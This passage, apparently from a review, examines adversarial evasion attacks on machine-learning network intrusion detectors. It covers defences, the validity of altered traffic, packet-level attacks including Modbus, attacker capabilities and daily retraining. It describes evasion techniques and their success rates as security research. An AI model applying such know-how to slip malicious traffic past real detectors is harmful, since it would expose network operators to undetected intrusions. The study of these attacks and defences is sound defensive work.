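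Debicha and colleagues then retrained the network with PGD examples making up 30% to 90% of the training data. This improved its resistance to PGD, although a strong enough attack still defeated it. Training with larger perturbations helped up to a point, while the share of adversarial examples made no consistent difference. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell slightly. They tested the defence only against PGD, so the experiment provides no evidence about model-agnostic attacks.

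### Whether protection carries over

FlowMerge still fooled a convolutional network trained on standard adversarial examples, an early case in which protection against one kind of attack did not extend to another. This is to be expected if the merged flows lay outside the training budget. In the invented example, averaging the malicious flow with the typical harmless one gives $(0.35,0.45,0.55)$. This changes the packet rate by 0.25, more than the budget of 0.2, and the strengthened detector's total is $-0.05$, so the merged flow passes.

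*Tiki-Taka* had already shown that training on gradient attacks could give only modest protection against query attacks. The more recent *AMDS* retrained its ensemble on equal parts unaltered and PGD-altered data, then tested it against attacks that the training had not included. The table also shows the full AMDS defence, which measures how much the six classifiers disagree, how uncertain they are and how far a flow lies from normal traffic. It then gives more weight to the classifiers that did best against the kind of attack it infers.

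| Test flows | Undefended | Trained on PGD | Full AMDS defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (L-infinity) | 95.9% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| FGSM | 95.9% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| SPSA | 95.7% | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Random noise | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Fixed offset | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| Unaltered | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |

Training on PGD did not improve resistance to the two most damaging attacks, the offset and the noise. Both exceeded the training budget of 0.02. The offset did so for every feature, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would do so for about 69% of them. The training could therefore have failed because of the size of the changes rather than the type of attack. The result for SPSA, the query attack, is harder to explain this way, because the ensemble became slightly worse at resisting it after training on PGD.

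The full defence did much better against random noise, but its designers had tuned it with the same kind of noise. It also seems to have raised the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 3.7%. These rates follow from the accuracies in the last row if all the unaltered flows were benign, as the published F1 scores on those flows suggest (49.6% without the defence and 32.7% with it). On UNSW-NB15, the defence gave no benefit, with accuracy under attack at 52.9% without it and 52.7% with it.

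*AMDS* also reports a success rate of only 4.2% for an attacker who knows the whole defence. But the undefended ensemble was 95.8% accurate on the same altered flows, so the attack barely worked even without a defence. The attack also did not lower the defence's suspicion score. The low success rate therefore probably reflects a weak search more than the strength of the defence.

Alatawi trained detectors on examples from all eight attacks and gave altered flows their own label, "adversarial". The attacks' average success rate fell from 56% to 25%, and an ensemble built from LightGBM reduced it to 3%, although ZOO still succeeded 27% of the time against this ensemble. A second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight algorithms had altered a flow. The ensemble may therefore have learned to recognise traces of particular algorithms, which would not help against an attack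 that left different traces. Alatawi did not test the ensemble on an attack left out of training.

Le and colleagues combined adversarial training with input filtering, several versions of each model and an anomaly detector. On RT_IOT2022, this defence raised XGBoost's accuracy under PGD from 28% to 76.5%, but reduced its accuracy on unaltered traffic from about 99.5% to 77.6%. With the defence, LightGBM and TabNet also scored about 77%, with or without an attack. These similar scores could mean that the defended models gave most flows the same common label, and Le and colleagues warn of collapsing performance on rare classes. On Web_IDS23, the defence reduced XGBoost's accuracy on unaltered traffic from 98.3% to 55.9%, and made it about a fifth less accurate when an attack set random features to zero.

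The defence did much less harm to the perceptron with shortcut connections. On Web_IDS23, the model's average accuracy under attack rose from about 76% to 86%, while its accuracy on unaltered traffic fell from 97.8% to 96.3%. A defence that severely harms one model can therefore do little harm to another. For XGBoost on the same dataset, adversarial training alone gave an average accuracy of about 92% under attack, far better than the full combination.

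A defender can also look for the traces of one known attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) presents two detectors for PANDA, a gradient attack that alters only the time between packets. One raises an alarm when timing values account for an unusually large share of an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It caught 99.7% of the altered samples, with two false alarms among 39,058 unaltered ones, but missed most of the altered scans of one smart bulb. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could evade both detectors by changing other fields. An attack such as TANTRA, which also changes timing but imitates the gaps between benign packets, might leave too little timing error to trigger the first detector.

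Ennaji and colleagues propose a defence, Adaptive Feature Poisoning, that is meant not to depend on a particular attack. It makes small changes to traffic features that an attacker seems to be exploring, so that response times and other signals mislead the attacker. They tested it against silent probing, transfer attacks and attacks that search for the decision boundary, and report that it prevented evasion without reducing the detector's accuracy. However, an attack that moves flows towards a benign average taken from recorded traffic needs no feedback, so corrupting feedback would not stop it.

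## Whether the altered traffic is valid and whether such attacks occur in practice

Many published success rates come from altering rows of flow statistics, not packets. Such a rate applies to a real network only if some sequence of packets would produce the altered row and still carry out the intrusion.

### Rows that no packets could produce

Suppose a malicious flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 500 bytes. The detector uses all three numbers, and a gradient attack treats them as separate inputs. If the gradient points toward more bytes, fewer packets and a smaller mean, the attack might change the values to 5,500 bytes, 9 packets and a mean of 450 bytes. But 9 packets with a mean of 450 bytes contain only 4,050 bytes, so no traffic could produce these values.

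The three features obey a fixed relation:

$$\text{total bytes} = \text{number of packets}\times\text{mean packet size}$$

An attacker can choose any two of a flow's packet count, total bytes and mean packet size, and those two determine the third. If a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, adding a 100-byte packet lowers the mean from 500 bytes to about 464. elShehaby and Matrawy call such unplanned changes side-effect features and note that they can help or hurt the attack, because they don't follow the gradient. Finding packets that produce a desired set of feature values is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

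Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, proposes four criteria for a valid adversarial example:

- every value lies within its possible range, so a packet length can't be negative;
- binary features are 0 or 1;
- category membership makes sense, so a flow doesn't use TCP and UDP at once;
- related features agree with one another, unlike the byte counts above.

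Clipping and rounding can enforce the first three. Agreement between features is harder to enforce because changing one value may require recalculating many others, and the recalculated row may no longer evade the detector.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, which Espindola, Santin and colleagues presented at a Brazilian security conference in 2026, counts how often gradient attacks break such relations. They trained a perceptron with three hidden layers on UNSW-NB15. It detected 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service flows, and they attacked the detected flows with FGSM and PGD. The detector used 24 timing features and 25 volume features, and each attack could change one group or both.

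They then applied eight checks to each row. Three compare pairs of columns that record the same byte total. One compares the variance of packet length with the square of its standard deviation. Three test whether a mean packet length lies between the minimum and the maximum. The last tests whether every column about returning packets is zero in flows where the victim sent nothing back. All the unaltered flows passed. The table gives the results at the largest budget, 0.1 on the scaled features. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out evasions that broke a check.

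| Features altered | Attack | Evasion rate | Evasions that broke a check | Evasion rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 58 of 2,942 | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 1,618 of 2,872 | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 3,422 of 3,467 | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 3,894 of 3,895 | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 2,867 of 2,910 | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 3,865 of 3,871 | 0.1% |

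When the attacks could change volume features, almost every successful attack produced a row that no traffic could produce. The timing attacks look far more realistic, but only one of the eight checks involves timing, and it applies only to flows without returning packets. None of the checks tests, for example, whether the average gap between packets is longer than the shortest gap. The 60.2% is therefore an upper limit.

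The volume checks, however, are very strict. For a flow of 10,000 bytes, a check fails if the two byte totals it compares differ by more than about a tenth of a byte. A failing row may be close to one that is possible and also evades the detector. Espindola and colleagues did not repair the failing rows and test them again, so the last column does not show what a more careful attacker could achieve.

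They also changed packet timing and length before extracting the features, and every resulting row passed the checks. This is expected, because the exporter computes all the features from the same packets. They could not match the new rows to the original flows, so they give no evasion rate for this part of the experiment.

### Traffic that exists but does no harm

A row can be valid even if the traffic it describes no longer does any harm. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, illustrate this with Slowloris, a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In their example, the server closes a connection after 30 seconds without a packet, and the original attack sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart. They consider three altered flows, any of which might fool a detector.

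| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Can the traffic exist? | Does it still do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | Yes | No, because the server closes the connection first |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No | – |

A detector that labels the flow with the 32-second gap benign is arguably right, but the same flow would harm a server with a 60-second limit. Whether an altered intrusion still works therefore depends on the victim as well as the packets, so it cannot be determined by checking a row of statistics.

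The obvious test is to run the altered intrusion against a real target and see whether it still works. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2023 survey by He and colleagues, which concluded that researchers had not thoroughly evaluated whether the examples produced by existing attacks remain malicious. Researchers more often limit the changes by rule, such as leaving packet contents alone or only adding to the traffic. Domico and colleagues' agent, for instance, can only increase bytes, packets and duration. Such rules prevent some failures, but an intrusion that keeps all its original bytes may still become too slow to work.

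### Two experiments on packets

Two studies from 2026 avoid impossible rows by changing the packets before computing the statistics. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent that alters a flow packet by packet. The agent's reward rises as the detector's output moves towards "benign" and falls as the flow's rate and packet sizes move away from their original values.

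The tests covered six detectors and five kinds of intrusion from CIC-IDS2017, NSL-KDD, and a version of UNSW-NB15. The average evasion rate was 92.8%. Rates ranged from 91.2% to 95.9% against a fully connected network and from 94.3% to 96.8% against a network with convolutional and LSTM layers. A random forest was slightly harder to evade, at 87.6% to 92.5%.

These rates come from the formula $A/(1-O)$, where $O$ is the share of malicious flows that passed the detector before alteration and $A$ is the share that passed after it. The formula gives a true evasion rate only if $A$ excludes flows that the detector had already missed. This matters most for the NSL-KDD flows, because 16.4% of them passed the convolutional-LSTM network before any alteration.

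PLAA also gives the attacker a lot of information. The agent learns from the detector's output throughout training, and its input is the same set of flow statistics that the detector uses, even though You et al. assume that the attacker doesn't know which features those are.

To preserve the intrusion, You and colleagues list what each type requires, such as a high rate and unchanged content for password guessing. The agent only adds to the original content. They then measure how far the packet lengths, gaps and rate of each successful flow differ from the original. For password guessing, the rate changed by 40% to 76% on average, depending on the detector. That is a large change for an intrusion that supposedly needs a high rate, and the measure doesn't show how many login attempts would still reach the server. The agent can also add TCP flags to a packet, and some flags end a connection.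 The evidence that the intrusions still work is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they evade the detectors.

The other experiment concerns Modbus TCP, a protocol that control stations in factories and power grids use to communicate with field devices. In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one machine, doesn't know the detector's exact features and never sees its output. The attacker delays malicious messages, pads them with extra bytes, or does both.

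The detectors were a decision tree, a random forest and an ensemble of boosted trees, so the results provide no direct evidence about neural networks. The detection rate fell below 50% in 31 of 45 combinations of detector, attacker's position and alteration. The table gives the random forest's detection rates when the attacker altered every malicious message.

| Machine the attacker controls | Unaltered | Delays | Extra bytes | Both |
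|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the industrial network | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Control station | 83.0% | 21.6% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| Field device | 92.1% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 27.3% |

Neither delays nor extra bytes worked everywhere. When the traffic came from the control station, delays alone hid most of it, but adding bytes as well restored detection almost to its original level. Galli and colleagues suggest that the combined changes resemble legitimate variation, but that would make the traffic harder to detect. The added bytes more likely pushed the flows across other thresholds in the trees, as happened when Atif and Ali moved flows towards the benign average.

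Galli and colleagues kept the messages in order, placed requests before their replies, respected the protocol's maximum length and discarded malformed messages. These checks establish that the traffic follows the protocol's rules, but not that it still does harm. The researchers edited recordings from a simulated substation and report no test in which a device received the altered messages. A recording can't show whether a real controller would accept a message with junk bytes at the end, or how its replies would change if a request arrived late.

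### What a realistic attacker has

In their 2021 work on realistic attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker's power over five elements of a detector. They assume the attacker already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to stay unnoticed. The table summarises their judgement of each element.

| Element | Most realistic case | Why more power is hard to obtain |
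|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access | Well-protected machines, or the vendor's own network, hold the data |
| Feature set | Partial knowledge, from expertise | The exact features may exist only inside the running detector |
| Trained model | No knowledge | Few accounts and machines can reach it, and its code may be unreadable |
| Feedback | None, or a few uncertain answers | Alerts go to administrators, and repeated queries attract attention |
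| Place of the change | Packets | Changing rows requires control of the software that extracts features |

An attacker who is already inside the network will find some attacks much easier, such as imitating recorded traffic or altering both sides of a botnet's communication. An outsider who sends an exploit to a web server can't do either of these.

Apruzzese and colleagues think that only skilled and highly motivated attackers could feasibly buy a copy of the victim's commercial detector to query in private. They have to find out which product the victim uses, pay for it and build a similar network around it. Even then, the victim may have configured its copy differently.

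Few experiments met these conditions when Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed the field. Their table covers work up to March 2021, and only five of its nearly forty entries involved changing traffic instead of features. They consider a 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward realistic. The attacker altered packets while knowing only some of the features, and the survey reports that detection fell from 99.9% to 70%. They rate a 2019 reinforcement-learning attack by Wu and colleagues as less feasible because it needed dozens of replies from the detector, although it evaded botnet detectors almost 80% of the time.

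By the same standard, PLAA alters traffic at a realistic point but assumes unrealistic feedback. The Modbus attack meets that standard much better because it works on packets and needs no feedback.

The five elements are useful for comparing assumptions, but Apruzzese and colleagues based the ranking on reasoning about how organisations protect their systems. They did not measure how often intruders obtain training data or identify a commercial product. They also stress that someone with enough resources could carry out any of these attacks.

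### The argument that evasion remains impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy go further in their draft of March 2026. They reviewed work published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram of the conditions an attacker has to meet. One branch covers changes to feature rows, which they consider highly impractical because an outsider can't reach the rows. The other covers packets. There the attacker has to keep the traffic acceptable to the network, keep the intrusion working, deal with side effects, and know enough about the detector's features and their scaling to move the row in the right direction.

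elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that attackers can usually meet all the conditions these attacks require. A packet with a faulty header gets dropped, and changing the text of a malicious database command will probably stop it from working. They also argue that anyone with enough control to see a detector's output could find a way past it by trial and error, without computing gradients.

They still accept three routes as partly practical, and describe a drawback of each:

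- Random changes to packets require no knowledge, but they may have no effect or make the traffic easier to detect.
- Side-channel readings such as response times, which Ennaji and colleagues used, vary with network load and take a long time to collect.
- A substitute model needs suitable training data. In *Adv-Bot*, a 2023 attack by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker had half of the target's training set.

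Experiments on packets address some of these objections. TANTRA changes only packet timing, and Sharon and colleagues point out that it does so before the detector extracts any features. Concerns about impossible rows and broken headers therefore don't apply, although the intrusion may become too slow. Attacks that need no access to the detector, such as small additions to botnet flows or the Modbus alterations, also avoid the problem of getting feedback from it.

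The remaining objection is that an attacker who can't see the detector's decisions doesn't know whether a change will help, and the Modbus results show how badly a reasonable guess can turn out. This uncertainty matters less to the operator of a large botnet, who can lose some machines and carry on, than to an intruder with a single foothold, who may lose it after one alert.

A per-flow success rate can also misrepresent the chance that a whole intrusion goes undetected, since an intrusion may need many flows. If each flow passed independently with PLAA's average probability of 92.8%, ten flows would all pass 47% of the time and fifty would all pass 2% of the time. Similar flows tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance could be much higher. An operator may also overlook one alert among many false ones. Experiments that score each flow separately don't measure either effect.

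### Detectors that retrain every day

Most experiments attack a detector that never changes, but a working detector may be retrained as the network it monitors changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested attacks that relied on knowledge a day or two old. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker had full access to the first day's model and used FGSM, BIM and PGD. The table gives detection rates under PGD.

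| Detector | Unaltered traffic | Attack before retraining | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining restored most of the lost detection, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. The fully connected network still missed 10% to 14% of the altered attacks, and did slightly worse on the second day than on the first.

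PGD reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 99.7% to 58.4%, mostly by causing false alarms. The network still caught 92% of the malicious flows, but the published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about three quarters of the altered benign ones.

The support vector machine's recovery is hard to explain. Changes that hid all the malicious flows on one day hid none on the next, and every score returned to its original value under all three attacks. Because a linear model gives each feature the same weight for every flow, the weights must have changed a great deal between the two days. Different days in this dataset contain different kinds of intrusion, so retraining may have altered the models more than retraining on a day of ordinary traffic would.

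A retrained detector is effectively a new model, and the attacker's copy of the old one serves as a substitute, so the experiment measures how well attacks transfer between two versions of a detector. FGSM, BIM and PGD are not designed to transfer. An attack that is, such as the one Zhang and colleagues compute on a mixture of models, might remain more effective after retraining, but elShehaby and Matrawy did not test one. They expect retraining not to affect random changes, since those don't depend on gradients.

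Retraining can also make a model misclassify altered inputs that it previously handled correctly, according to evidence cited by elShehaby and Matrawy. Learning from live traffic exposes a detector to poisoning, although Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an intruder can't tell whether particular flows end up in the training data.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Neither elShehaby and Matrawy nor Apruzzese and colleagues describe a confirmed case of an intruder using an adversarial example against a neural NIDS in operation. The closest to a general finding is in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and academia. elShehaby and Matrawy report that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients, and that they argue attackers evade machine learning with simpler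 methods that work. The paper covers machine-learning security in general and does not focus on NIDS.

That finding counts mainly against model-based attacks. An intruder can slow some traffic or add a few bytes without computing a gradient, and these changes may amount to the kind of model-agnostic attack that worked against botnet detectors in the laboratory.

Researchers have evaded at least one deployed detector that is not a NIDS, the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Liang and colleagues reduced a malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45. The filter ran on the user's computer, so Liang and colleagues could query it without limit and see every output, which is rarely possible with a NIDS.

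Evidence from practitioners is also thin. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study of industry by Kumar and colleagues, which found that organisations knew about adversarial attacks but did not make them a top priority because no defence was truly effective in practice. This finding does not show how often attackers targeted those organisations. Intruders may also have had few neural detectors to evade, because operators adopted them slowly.

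Even a successful attack would be hard to confirm. Evasion raises no alert, so operators would learn of the intrusion only if something else revealed it. Investigators would then need the stored traffic and the exact version of the model that processed it. The vendor may be the only one with access to the model, and a detector that retrains daily may have already replaced that version.

They would also have to show that the detector would have caught the intrusion in its original form. Researchers have both the original and altered flows in an experiment, but in a real intrusion usually only the altered traffic crosses the network, so a missed attack looks the same whether someone disguised it or the detector was never able to recognise it.

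Proving that an attacker intended to evade a neural network would be harder still. Malware may pause between messages to avoid a rate limit, or pad them to defeat a signature, without its author considering neural networks at all. An attacker who computed gradients would do so on their own computer, and the calculation would leave no trace in the victim's network. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.
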